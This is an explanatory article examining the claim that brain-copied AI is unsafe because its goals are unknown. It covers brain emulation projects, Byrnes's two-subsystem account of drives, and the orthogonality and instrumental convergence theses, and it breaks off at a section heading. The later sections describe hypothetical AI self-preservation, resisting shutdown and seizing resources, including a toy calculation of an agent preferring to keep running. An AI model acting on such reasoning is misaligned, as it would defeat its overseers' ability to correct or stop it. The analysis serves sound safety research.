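# The claim that brain-copied AI is unsafe because its goals are unknown

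## What brain-copied AI is and where the claim comes from

Brain-copied AI is artificial intelligence whose makers have copied its main functions from the brain without reproducing any particular person. Older writing on AI safety calls it "neuromorphic AI", meaning neuron-shaped. According to an early entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum long interested in the risks of advanced AI, such a system is unsafe "because its goals are unknown". The worry is that engineers could copy the brain's functions well enough to produce a working system and still have little idea what it would try to do. No brain-copied system exists that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person can, so the claim is a prediction about machines that some researchers and investors hope to build.

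### Four kinds of system

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pictured programmers who learn a few of the brain's basic principles and build a system with elements "cribbed from biology", without getting the biological details right. Some of those principles were already familiar: the brain is a neural network, it learns from reward, and it processes perception in layers. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, used a looser definition that covers any general AI "based loosely on the principles of the human brain". An ordinary artificial neural network comes close to meeting it. The wiki's stricter definition requires that most of the functionality come from the brain, which gives the claim a subject distinct from ordinary neural networks. The American startup Flourish plans to find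 the method by which the brain thinks and run it on a computer, but this is still only a plan.

Whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, accurate enough to behave as its owner would. In Bostrom's outline, technicians preserve a brain, slice it thinly and scan the slices. Software then traces the connections between neurons, and a large computer runs this map together with models of each type of neuron. Nobody has done this for a person. The most advanced attempt on any animal with legs is on the fruit fly, which the startup Eon Systems says it has emulated.

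*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition in which a simulation matches the outputs of its target, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The report illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. The report counts a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of a brain's neurons.

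Partial brain emulation copies only some of a brain's parts or learning methods. Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes a small example, a model of how fruit flies groom themselves. Gizem Özdil and her colleagues built the model from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them, and used it to identify 10 types of neuron that probably coordinate the movements. The model predicted that activating one inhibitory type would stop the grooming, and activating that type in live flies stopped it almost immediately.

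De novo AI is AI that people design or train without copying a brain. It includes the language models behind ChatGPT, even though their neural networks descend from a simplified description of the neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts developed in the 1940s. The historian of science Matthew Cobb dismisses that description in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025): "Nervous systems aren't wired up like that at all."

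These kinds are not sharply distinct. Bostrom thought it likely that emulation technology would first produce a "distorted human-ish mind", and that even before then the research would contribute to brain-copied AI.

Engineers also use "neuromorphic" to describe computer chips whose circuits imitate neurons, such as Intel's Loihi, which passes information in brief pulses. These chips can run programs that aren't based on the brain, and a brain-copied AI could run on ordinary graphics processors. The safety claim is about where the program came from, regardless of the hardware it runs on.

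### The wiki entry and its revision

The original text of LessWrong's *Neuromorphic AI* is three sentences long. A user named Alex_Altair created the entry, according to the edit history on *Neuromorphic AI* at the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site. The text defines the term and says that, as a consequence, the system's creators do not necessarily understand its inner workings beyond what they need to simulate them. It concludes, "It is considered an unsafe form of AI, because its goals are unknown."

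Another user, plex, later rewrote the verdict, with the note "expanding a little on why this is a bad idea". In LessWrong's current wording, brain-copied AI is "more unsafe" than either whole brain emulation or de novo AI because it lacks both the "high quality replication of human values" of an emulation and the "good theoretical guarantees" that a cleaner design may give de novo AI. The current wording no longer includes the phrase about unknown goals. The page's most recent edit, which LessWrong dates to 30 December 2024, did not change the comparison.

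The new text changes the claim as well as expanding it. The old sentence was about the safety of brain-copied AI alone, whereas the new one ranks it against two other kinds, and that ranking could be true even if all three are fairly safe or all three are terrible. The new text is also much more specific about the goals than "unknown", since denying that a system has a high-quality copy of human values leaves room for a poor copy. The remark about guarantees keeps part of the old reason, because nobody can prove much about the behaviour of a machine they do not understand. Bostrom preferred the mathematical route to AI over the neuromorphic one for similar reasons.

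### The argument in premises

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that deals with learning from reward, offers the easiest way to see what a "goal" might be. A learning agent, such as a dog learning to sit on command, acts in a situation and changes its behaviour based on the result. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as whether to sit, jump or bark when the owner says "sit". Its reward function is the rule that scores what happens next, with a high score for a biscuit and a low one for a scolding. If sitting brings a biscuit, learning shifts the policy so that the dog sits more readily next time. In symbols, the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, the reward function yields a number $r_t$ at each moment $t$, and learning adjusts $\pi$ to raise the expected total $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$,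 where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The owner controls the biscuits but not the reward function, which consists of the dog's innate drives, such as hunger, pain and the desire for company. The dog may also come to want things that those drives do not score directly, such as the rustle of the biscuit bag. These acquired wants are its learned values. A question about a system's goals can be about its reward function or its learned values, and the answers may differ.

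Neither version of the wiki entry sets out its reasoning in steps. The original seems to need three premises:

1. The makers of a brain-copied AI copy functions that they do not understand.
2. So they do not know what goals the system has.
3. A capable system with unknown goals is likely to act against human interests.

These premises imply that a capable brain-copied AI is unsafe. Alex_Altair wrote a cautious version of the first premise ("not necessarily understood") and left the third unstated.

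Whether the argument needs its third premise depends on what "unsafe" means. If it means that the machine will probably do harm, the argument fails without that premise. But engineers also call a bridge unsafe when nobody knows what load it will bear, and in that sense the first two premises are enough. This weaker reading is much easier to defend and also less alarming, since it supports demanding tests but not predicting disaster.

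Bostrom supports the first premise with a comparison to school exams, where a pupil needs less understanding of the subject to copy a classmate's answers than to work them out. He made the same complaint about genetic algorithms, which use large amounts of computing power to breed and select candidate programs, so the premise isn't specific to brains. One objection is that makers might copy the brain's way of learning, which they understand poorly, but write the reward function themselves. They would then understand the part that bears most directly on goals, though the example of the dog and the biscuit bag shows why even that might not be enough to determine what goals the system develops.

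Most of the dispute is about the second premise. It is possible to know a system's goals without understanding its mechanism, just as people judge what their neighbours want without knowing any neuroscience. Researchers might infer the goals from the system's behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning, or read them from its wiring and activity. The main counterargument is that if the design is human enough, copied innate drives or a human upbringing would give the system human-like values, and its makers would know its goals roughly as they know their own. Zanichelli and colleagues list a version of this hope among the motives for brain emulation, suggesting that an AI whose architecture mirrors the human one might be easier to align with human values.

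That counterargument also applies to the third premise, because a system with human-like values would presumably be less inclined to act against human interests. But people have human values and still harm one another, sometimes on a large scale, so the objector also has to show that human-like values would be good enough in a machine with unusual power.

Others dispute the third premise and ask why unknown goals should be harmful, since parents do not know what a newborn will grow up to want either. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Not all of its defenders treat it as a law. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, has revised his introductory series on the subject. According to a summary posted under *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*,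 he holds that convergence is not inevitable but becomes likely in sufficiently capable reinforcement learners that care about outcomes.

A last objection is that even if all three premises are true, they may apply equally to de novo AI. This doesn't affect the original sentence, but it could undermine the revised one, which depends on a contrast between the two kinds of AI.

### How far real projects have come

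Flourish is the best-funded declared attempt at something like brain-copied AI. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026) relays Wired's 4 June 2026 account of the company's search for the brain's "core algorithm". Investors valued the company at 2.5 billion dollars, and Bezos contributed about a fifth of the new funding. Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon founded Flourish in 2025. They plan a laboratory with electron microscopes, where one focus will be cortical columns, groups of neurons that many researchers believe are central to how the brain processes information. They reportedly expect a breakthrough within five years.

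Flourish has conceded that it has no results to show yet, according to bb.lv's *Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (2026), a Russian-language report that also draws on Wired. Reardon wants a synthetic brain that runs on 50 watts or less. The pitch to investors named two problems, energy use and continual learning, and promised a system with the computing power, learning ability and energy needs of a human brain. The parts of the pitch that bb.lv quotes do not mention the system's goals. Because a pitch is not a safety plan, this omission is only weak evidence that the makers set out to copy abilities first.

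Brain emulation has a longer record, which matters here because of the spillover Bostrom expected. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. Mapping has advanced fastest. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about 16,500 dollars for the first worm connectome to roughly 100 dollars in recent work on larval zebrafish. Researchers have complete connectomes of the worm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. For the mouse, the largest dense reconstruction is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. For humans, there is a sample of similar size, in which people have fully checked 104 neurons.

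Recording what neurons do is harder than mapping their connections. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the nervous system in the worm. Most models also omit neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine change how whole circuits behave. So researchers can often tell which neurons connect but not what the connections do.

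The fly simulations of 2026 illustrate this gap. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) reported that in March Eon Systems connected a model of the fly's brain to a virtual body that walks, feeds and cleans itself. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events such as contact with food into currents in sensory neurons, simulates how the activity spreads, and reads the output of a few neurons. Two types of neuron control steering, one sets forward speed, and another extends the mouthparts. The company claims this is the first full emulation of a fly brain in a simulated body, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the brain model is based on work Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Only the link to the body was new, and Eon had not released it.

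That brain model is very simple. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that Shiu's team gave every neuron the same electrical properties. They set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses, marking it as excitatory or inhibitory, and multiplying by one constant that they found by trial and error. Strikingly, this still produces recognisable behaviour. But Eon's fly has no plasticity, so its connections do not change with experience, and Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* reports that it therefore cannot form long-term memories. A static network sits at the "pure simulation" end of Zanichelli and colleagues' scale for plasticity. Such a network is also poorly suited to studying where goals come from, because it cannot learn values.

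On 3 September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced a fuller map in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. It is the connectome of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, including the nerve cord that carries signals to the body, and was made by the HHMI Janelia research campus, Google and partners. Within days, hobbyists had posted videos of "fly brains" playing computer games. Mineault, a neuroscientist, looked at the code where he could find it and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and in some, a flexible trained program added on top of the connectome did most of the playing.

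A University of Washington experiment was designed to demonstrate the same point. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026), Bingni Brunton and two others connected the wiring of a worm to the body of a fly. The worm network received the fly body's sensations, and the team used reinforcement learning to train a second, artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked much like a fly. Since a worm has no legs, its wiring cannot have encoded how a fly walks, and the team calls the result "biologically meaningless". Lifelike behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a copy reproduces the original's internal workings, including whatever produced the original's gait or goals.

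Emulating a mammal's brain is a long way off. Eon says it will emulate a mouse brain within two years, but Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping one would cost $200 to $300 million for imaging and another $7 to $21 billion for human proofreading. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a human emulation is "likely a few decades away". These estimates are for emulation, which needs a map of the whole brain. A brain-copied AI needs only enough of the brain's working principles to be useful, and nobody knows how many that is, so we can't use these estimates to predict when the first one could appear.

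## What counts as a goal in a brain, and what a partial copy leaves out

Engineers who copy only some of the brain's working principles might leave out the ones that give people their goals. Whether this happens depends on what "goal" means, and people use the word for at least four different things in a brain.

### Four things called a goal

A runner's dislike of hunger is an innate drive, while her wish to run a marathon in under four hours is a learned value. Byrnes makes the same distinction in *Two subsystems*, a post in his introductory series, where his example of an explicit goal is getting out of debt. People develop such goals from their innate drives and what they have learned about the world.

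An economist who watched the runner for a year might ignore what goes on in her head and look for the preferences that best fit her behaviour. These preferences would be a ranking of her options in which she nearly always picks the top one. The ranking could predict her choices well and still misrepresent her reasons for them. If she stays at home when it rains, a dislike of getting wet and a fear of slipping would explain her behaviour equally well.

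What evolution selected for explains where a person's drives came from, but it is a poor guide to what she will do. Ancestors who enjoyed sugar and sex left more descendants, so a biologist might say that her appetites aim at reproduction. But she isn't trying to have descendants when she eats cake, and if she uses contraception, she satisfies her sex drive while preventing the reproduction it was selected for.

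Learned values matter most directly for safety because a system acts on them in new situations. Innate drives matter because they keep shaping those values as long as the system learns. Preferences fitted to behaviour are evidence about both, but may not correspond to anything inside the system.

### Three ways for a goal to be unknown

"Unknown" is just as ambiguous, and can mean three things. There may be a fact about what the goal is that nobody has measured. The makers may not have chosen the goal, though they could still know what it is. For example, parents don't decide that their child will like sugar, but they usually expect it. Or the goal may be indeterminate, so that there is no fact to find. Someone who has never thought about whether she wants to live for a thousand years might say yes or no depending on how the question came up, and pressing her would create an answer that did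 not exist before.

The complaint in the original wiki entry seems to be about measurement, since it depends on how little the makers understand. The later wording mentions theoretical guarantees, which makes it closer to a complaint about choice.

Suppose technicians emulate the runner's whole brain accurately. She and her friends can say a good deal about what she wants. Her goals are unknown mostly in the sense that the technicians did not choose them, but people don't choose their neighbours' goals either, so this is not much reason for alarm. A few goals would remain unmeasured, such as the ones she hides. Others would be indeterminate, since nothing in her life has settled what she would want as software running a hundred times faster than her friends. The emulation would also keep learning, so what people knew about her on the day of the scan would gradually go out of date.

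The simulated fly from Eon Systems has fixed connections, so it cannot acquire learned values, and it keeps what the original fly had learned only as far as the synapse counts record it. It may also lack drives. The program extends the mouthparts when food touches the right sensors, but if it lacks neuromodulation, as most such models do, hunger has no obvious way to rise and fall. An observer could describe this behaviour as a preference for sugar or as a fixed reflex, and there may be nothing in the simulation that settles which is right. Evolution selected the real fly's wiring for leaving offspring, which the simulation cannot do. Measuring the program more closely would not help much to identify its goals, because it may not have any in most senses of the word.

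In a third case, the closest to the one intended in the wiki entry, the makers copy a cortex and attach a reward function of their own. To say which of the copy's goals are unknown, we need an account of what the cortex contributes to a person's goals and what comes from elsewhere. Byrnes has worked out such an account in detail.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (last revised January 2026), Byrnes distinguishes the parts of the brain that "learn from scratch" from the rest. Early in life, their outputs help the animal no more often than chance, and they become useful only through learning, much like a neural network with random initial settings. He calls these parts the learning subsystem and includes in it the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum, which together make up over 90% of the human brain by volume.

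On Byrnes's account, the genome specifies the rules by which the cortex learns, its large-scale wiring, and settings such as how quickly each region changes, but not its content. The cortex is therefore not a blank slate in the old sense. Byrnes would even accept 50,000 different learning methods in 50,000 patches of cortex, although he doubts there are so many.

The remaining tenth, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem, and it works from birth. It consists of many specific routines that help one species survive, and Byrnes compares it to the part of a tax program that attaches a particular form for customers in a particular state. When an animal is undernourished, one routine makes it feel hungry, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, lowers fertility and dulls pain. Some routines work without the cortex. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that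 detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run.

The two subsystems produce goals together. The steering subsystem sends reward signals to the learning subsystem, which adjusts itself to get more reward. A person and a squirrel might therefore have cortexes that learn in similar ways and still want very different things, because the human brainstem rewards something like high social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts. Byrnes admits this is oversimplified. He compares it to machine learning, where the same program can become good at chess or at Go depending on which game it gets rewards for.

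On this account, the steering subsystem cannot refer directly to the concepts that people think with. The cortex learns concepts such as debt, popularity and soy sauce during life, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will store them. Byrnes thinks this is why the brain processes vision twice. The visual cortex learns whatever patterns turn up, while the superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem, produces a cruder picture that innate reactions can use from the start. A programmer would have the same difficulty. "Cure Alzheimer's disease" would be an unlabeled pattern somewhere in the trained system, so the programmer could not simply write a reward function that refers to it.

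### What builders would copy and what they would leave out

Byrnes writes about "brain-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He defines it in *What's the problem*, the first post of the series, as any system that gets its intelligence from the same main ingredients as people do, even if its makers reinvented those ingredients without looking at a brain. That is wider than brain-copied AI, though the argument applies to both. He expects the makers to leave out whatever they can to save work. Some highly intelligent people were born without a sense of smell or the use of their limbs, and people born without a cerebellum have held down jobs, so none of these seems essential.

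Byrnes thinks intelligence doesn't require most human drives. In *Two subsystems* he sorts the possible contents of a steering subsystem by whether intelligence requires them. Curiosity is probably required, at least early in training. An innate pull towards human faces and speech may be too, since without it a curious machine might study the shapes of clouds forever. He does not think the drives behind love, guilt and a sense of justice are required, and points to high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of the usual social drives and yet understand the world well enough. A steering subsystem could also contain drives that no animal has ever had, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance.

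He expects future systems, by default, to have the drives that intelligence requires plus some that their programmers made up. Other human drives would be included only if researchers worked out how they function and persuaded developers to add them. So a partial copy would still have drives. Its source code would contain what *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* describes as a "reward function slot", where programmers could put anything.

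Researchers would copy the cortex first because it seems easier to understand than the steering subsystem. Replying to a 2026 post, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes says that the cortex runs one large and fairly uniform learning method, so understanding one piece of it helps explain much of the rest. The steering subsystem, by contrast, contains a few thousand distinct groups of neurons with different jobs, such as tracking loneliness. He estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups each year. If there are 3,000, the work would take 300 years at that pace. These are rough numbers from a forum discussion, but they would have to be very wrong for the two tasks to be equally hard.

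In the same reply he dismisses copying without understanding as impractical. He says even the fastest modern computer cannot run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time by simulating each transistor of the original hardware. If he is right, the first premise of the wiki argument is wrong about the most likely kind of brain-copied AI, because its makers would need to understand the learning method quite well. The argument's conclusion could still hold, because on his account the learning method does not determine the goals. The makers could understand the method thoroughly and still not know what goals the system would develop.

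### The evidence for the division and the case against it

If the cortex is useless at first, then anything a newborn does to help itself survive must come from elsewhere in the brain. In support, *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* cites Morton and Johnson, who wrote in 1991 that evidence increasingly suggested that mechanisms below the cortex mainly control newborn behaviour. It also cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex has no control over the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond.

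Byrnes acknowledges that such evidence is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue or just stick out their own at anything interesting, including flashing lights. A three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds in which to learn, and some learning may happen in the womb. It can also be hard to tell which part of the brain produces a given movement.

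Other evidence comes from how similar the cortex is from place to place. Its regions differ in their layers and cell shapes, but at least some of these differences are gradual. We would expect gradual differences if evolution had adjusted the settings of a single learning method, but they would be odd if neighbouring regions ran unrelated programs. A shared method that receives different inputs in different places would also explain how similar tissue in the adult cortex comes to handle vision, movement and language. Byrnes holds this view strongly, though he says opinions differ.

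The evidence for the role of the hypothalamus is more direct. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate aggression, and others that coordinate parenting and sociability. Some of these circuits change with experience, but only in narrow ways. One makes a mouse more aggressive if it keeps winning fights. Another raises a rat's usual appetite for salt after repeated dangerous shortages. A circuit like this may need only one adjustable number, whereas Byrnes estimates that the learning subsystem has billions or trillions.

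He goes further and claims that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from such circuits. He supports this partly by analogy with MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from reward. If a programmer set its reward to zero in every situation, it would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. This is true of MuZero but is weaker evidence about people, because the two sides disagree about whether the human brain learns that way.

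The main opponents are evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think evolution gave the mind specialised innate modules. Some other researchers, who speak of "evolutionary pretraining", accept that the cortex resembles a learning program but think evolution has already trained it, so that it can do useful things from the start. Byrnes rejects both views, though he warns in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that his summary of who believes what is "caricatured".

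This dispute affects what a partial copy would leave out. If Byrnes is right, copying the cortex's learning method reproduces nearly everything the cortex has at birth, but no human goals. If his opponents are right, the newborn cortex already contains some human inclinations. A copy of the learning rules alone would lose these inclinations, along with some useful abilities, but a more faithful copy of the initial wiring might keep both.

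Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* argues that evolution probably built many highly specific cost functions, which are scores that training tries to reduce, and that these may train different parts of the cortex. Its author has held this view since 2016. Byrnes, whose synthesis the author admires, also thinks that the main reward signal reaches only part of the learning subsystem and that other parts need their own signals. The makers of a copied cortex might then have to supply dozens of training signals, some affecting what the system perceives and others what it wants.

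Critics may also notice a resemblance to the "triune brain", a popular theory from the 1960s and 1970s in which evolution added an emotional layer on top of a reptilian one, then a rational neocortex on top of both. Byrnes agrees that the theory is rubbish, since the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of all three layers. His own division does not require either part to be older. He sees the same division in fruit flies, where smell signals go both to the mushroom body, which learns, and to a separate region called the lateral horn.

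The argument about goals does not depend on exactly how much of the brain learns from scratch, which is the least certain part of this account. Even a cortex full of innate content would presumably need signals from the hypothalamus to make food more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one. A copy without those signals would still lack the animal's drives.

### The same learner with different drives

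A small calculation makes the gap concrete. Suppose a copied learning subsystem repeatedly faces the same choice with another person. Taking everything is worth 10 to the system and −8 to the other person. Sharing is worth 6 to the system and 5 to the other person. The programmer fills the slot with a reward function that adds up both payoffs, giving the other person's welfare a weight $w$:

$$r = \text{own payoff} + w \times \text{other person's payoff}$$

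Taking then yields a reward of $10 - 8w$ and sharing yields $6 + 5w$. Sharing is better only if

$$6 + 5w > 10 - 8w, \quad\text{so}\quad 13w > 4 \quad\text{and}\quad w > \tfrac{4}{13} \approx 0.31.$$

The system can learn by a very simple method. It keeps an estimate $Q(a)$ of how rewarding each action $a$ is. After every trial it moves the estimate a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reward it received:

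$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,[r - Q(a)]$$

Once the system has tried both actions often enough, it picks the one with the higher estimate. If $w$ is 0.30, the estimates settle at 7.6 for taking and 7.5 for sharing, so the system takes. If $w$ is 0.32, they settle at 7.44 for taking and 7.6 for sharing, so it shares. Both systems learn by the same method, so a neuroscientist who understood that method completely but had not seen $w$ could not predict which one would take and leave the other person 8 points worse off.

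Real social drives are surely not a single number. The calculation also leaves out the difficulty about concepts, because the program must detect how the other person is doing before it can give that any weight. (Byrnes has a theory of how human social drives manage this.) Suppose the programmer uses a crude signal and counts the other person as well off whenever they smile. The system might then come to value smiles and find ways of getting them that do the person no good. In that case, the programmer would be wrong about the learned values despite knowing the reward function exactly.

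So the wiki's sentence is partly false for a copied cortex with a new reward function. The makers chose the system's drives and can read them in the source code, but they don't know its learned values. Those values don't exist before training, and nobody has measured them after it. An observer could fit preferences to the system's behaviour only after running it, which is late if the worry is about what it will do. Evolution selected the original learning method because it helped animals survive and reproduce, which is very little evidence of what the method will do with a reward function that no animal has had.

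The makers could instead scan an adult's cortex, rather than copy only its way of learning. The scan would include that person's learned values, so the system would presumably start with similar ones. But if it kept learning from a reward function that the person never had, those values could drift, and knowing the person well would help less and less in predicting the system's goals.

### How training fills the gaps in a copy

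A team that tried to emulate the whole brain, including its drives, would not have to invent a reward function, but it would still have to deal with whatever its scans missed. One solution is to use machine learning to adjust the missing parameters until the emulation performs well.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that filling gaps in an emulation with trained parts weakens the case for its safety, which rests on the emulation being, in effect, a particular human with human values. Training rewards parts that work, whether or not a human brain has them, and a training signal for usefulness is much easier to devise than one for being humanlike. The post imagines an emulation that is just like a person over 30 seconds but slowly diverges, because engineers trained its learning process to be as effective as a human's without making it the same. The more gaps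 a team fills this way, the less it can rely on the original person's good character.

The post's author claims no expertise in neuroscience and describes these opinions as mostly recent. The argument also assumes that there was a good case for safety to begin with. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, another forum post, denies this. Still, the argument is specific enough to compare with a real model.

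The clearest example is a model of the fruit fly's visual system. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) describes a network of 45,669 model neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome supplied the wiring and the number of synapses in each connection, and other measurements indicated whether a connection excites or inhibits. Nobody had measured how quickly each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage, or how strong a single synapse is between each pair of types. Assuming that all neurons of a type are alike reduced these unknowns to 734 numbers.

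To find the numbers, they trained the network to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed of motion across an image, in a set of video sequences. A second, smaller network translated the activity of the model neurons into an estimate, and an optimisation program adjusted both networks to reduce the error. The smaller network received only a snapshot of activity at each instant, so the motion detection had to happen in the fly model.

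Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model without using any recordings of neural activity. The models' typical response correctly indicated whether each of 32 types of neuron responds more strongly to increases or decreases in light. The models also reproduced the direction-sensitive neurons that the fly's motion pathway is known for.

The model needed both the wiring and the training to predict well. When the team kept the full connectome but chose the unknown numbers at random, the model still predicted preferences for light and dark, but it did badly on the direction of motion. Models given only which types of neuron connect to which also did poorly. Zanichelli and colleagues emphasise how much the model depends on correct wiring. Its dependence on training is more relevant to the question of goals, because the team chose the task it was trained on. *The (Butter)fly Dream*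 (2026) uses an untrained version of the same model, which keeps the wiring, the synapse counts and the signs of the connections, with default or randomly drawn values for everything else.

The researchers chose the training task themselves rather than deriving it from the connectome. *A Connectome Based Hexagonal Lattice Convolutional Network Model* (Tschopp, Reiser and Turaga, 2018) describes an earlier model of the fly's first two visual stages, trained to track objects. Each team made a sensible choice, and both models developed direction-sensitive neurons of the right kind. But a fly's visual system does many things besides detecting motion, as Lappalainen and colleagues acknowledge, and training on a different task could produce different parameter values.

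Even with the same wiring and the same task, the 50 versions differed in how a type of neuron called T4c responded to motion. In a real fly, T4c responds to upward motion. It did so in one cluster of versions, but in another it responded to downward motion, and in a third it had no preferred direction. The average error on the task was 5.297 for the correct cluster and 5.316 for the cluster that responded to downward motion, a difference of less than half a percent, so performance alone gave little reason to prefer the correct one.

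However, across the 50 versions, those with lower error also tended to have more realistic neurons. The review article *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* describes a similar success in a network with connections modelled on the mouse retina. The network learned to predict the direction of moving dots and developed units that resemble the retina's direction-sensitive cells. In circuits like these, evolution and modelling seem to have produced much the same solution.

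Lappalainen and colleagues also built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, pretended to know only the wiring, and tried to recover the rest by training copies. When the original networks had only 10% of the possible connections, the correlation between neuron activity in the copies and in the originals was 0.85. With 80%, it fell to 0.38. Adding a rough estimate of each connection's strength raised it above 0.9 in every case. So training can fill gaps well if the wiring leaves few possibilities open or if good measurements are available. But the copies learned the same task as the originals, and nobody can write down the equivalent task for a human hypothalamus.

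The task of estimating motion shaped the fly model's numbers, but it is not a drive inside the model. Tuning a copy to perform a task would become a problem if the missing numbers were part of its drives. Suppose a scan recovered everything about the sharing system except the weight $w$, and engineers tuned $w$ to make the copy perform well. If they measured performance by the points the copy earns for itself, they would get 10 from any $w$ below 4/13 and only 6 from any $w$ above it, so they would end up with a system that takes. If they counted both parties' points, sharing would win by 11 to 2, and they would end up with a system that shares. In either case, $w$ would reflect the engineers' idea of good performance, and they would not have learned how much the scanned person cared about others.

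Better measurement could reduce this problem. For the fly model, knowing the preferred direction of T4c was enough to rule out the wrong versions and correct two other types of neuron. *FlyHack* (2026) cites a more general finding by Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) that wiring alone often doesn't determine how such networks behave, but that adding recordings from a few well-chosen neurons can. This requires a living brain to record from and a way to know which neurons to choose.

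## Why unknown goals are thought to be dangerous

Engineers could fill the gaps in a copied brain by guesswork and still end up with a harmless system. Not knowing the system's goals is a reason for alarm only if the third premise of the wiki's argument also holds, that a capable system with unknown goals is likely to act against human interests. Defenders of this premise usually rely on the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses.

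### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals can vary independently. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal, such as money, for what it brings. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow attributes to Bostrom the view that intelligence by itself doesn't make an agent more inclined to want some things than others. A system could be extremely intelligent and want only to make paperclips or dance the Macarena. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, pictures a huge map of possible minds on which all of humanity fits inside a tiny circle.

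Byrnes's account of the brain gives the orthogonality thesis a mechanism, since AIs with the same copied cortex could learn very different goals depending on their reward functions. But the thesis only claims that such differences are possible. Someone who knows how a particular AI was built might still be able to make a good guess about its goals.

Crawford (2023) credits Steve Omohundro with first proposing, in 2008, that AI systems would have certain "basic drives", which Bostrom called instrumental goals in 2012. The word "drives" is confusing because, unlike hunger, these are not innate, and nobody has to build them in. A system whose goal is to calculate digits of π will calculate more of them if it keeps running and has more computers, so it has a reason to seek both. Bostrom's list of instrumental goals is survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and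 more resources. He added that people might get in the way of a system pursuing these goals, and that human bodies are a physical resource.

Bostrom's 2012 statement of the thesis is that these means would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. If he is right, not knowing a brain-copied AI's goals shouldn't reassure its makers, because they should expect it to resist shutdown and gather resources whatever its goals are.

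### A choice between one outcome and three

A small example shows why keeping options open might be useful to an agent with almost any goals. Suppose a system can accept shutdown, which leads to a single outcome, or keep running, which leaves three outcomes open. It could then calculate digits of π, make paperclips or tend a garden. We don't know how much it values any of the four outcomes, so we treat the four values as independent draws from one continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Three of them are behind the open choice, so

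$$P(\text{best outcome is behind the open choice}) = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

A system that pursues its favourite outcome will therefore keep running three times out of four, even though we never assumed that it dislikes shutdown. If continuing to run leaves $n$ outcomes reachable, the probability is $n/(n+1)$, which is 99% when $n$ is 99.

Now suppose the system is copied from a brain, and that copying gives a 0.9 chance of a drive that ranks the single outcome first. If the drive is absent, the values are random as before. The open choice can then contain the best outcome only in the remaining tenth of cases:

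$$P = 0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times \tfrac{3}{4} = 0.075.$$

Adding more outcomes barely changes this. Even if the open choice includes a million outcomes, the probability stays below 0.1. The 0.9 is invented, but the calculation shows that a little knowledge of where a system's goals came from can matter more than the number of goals it might have had.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

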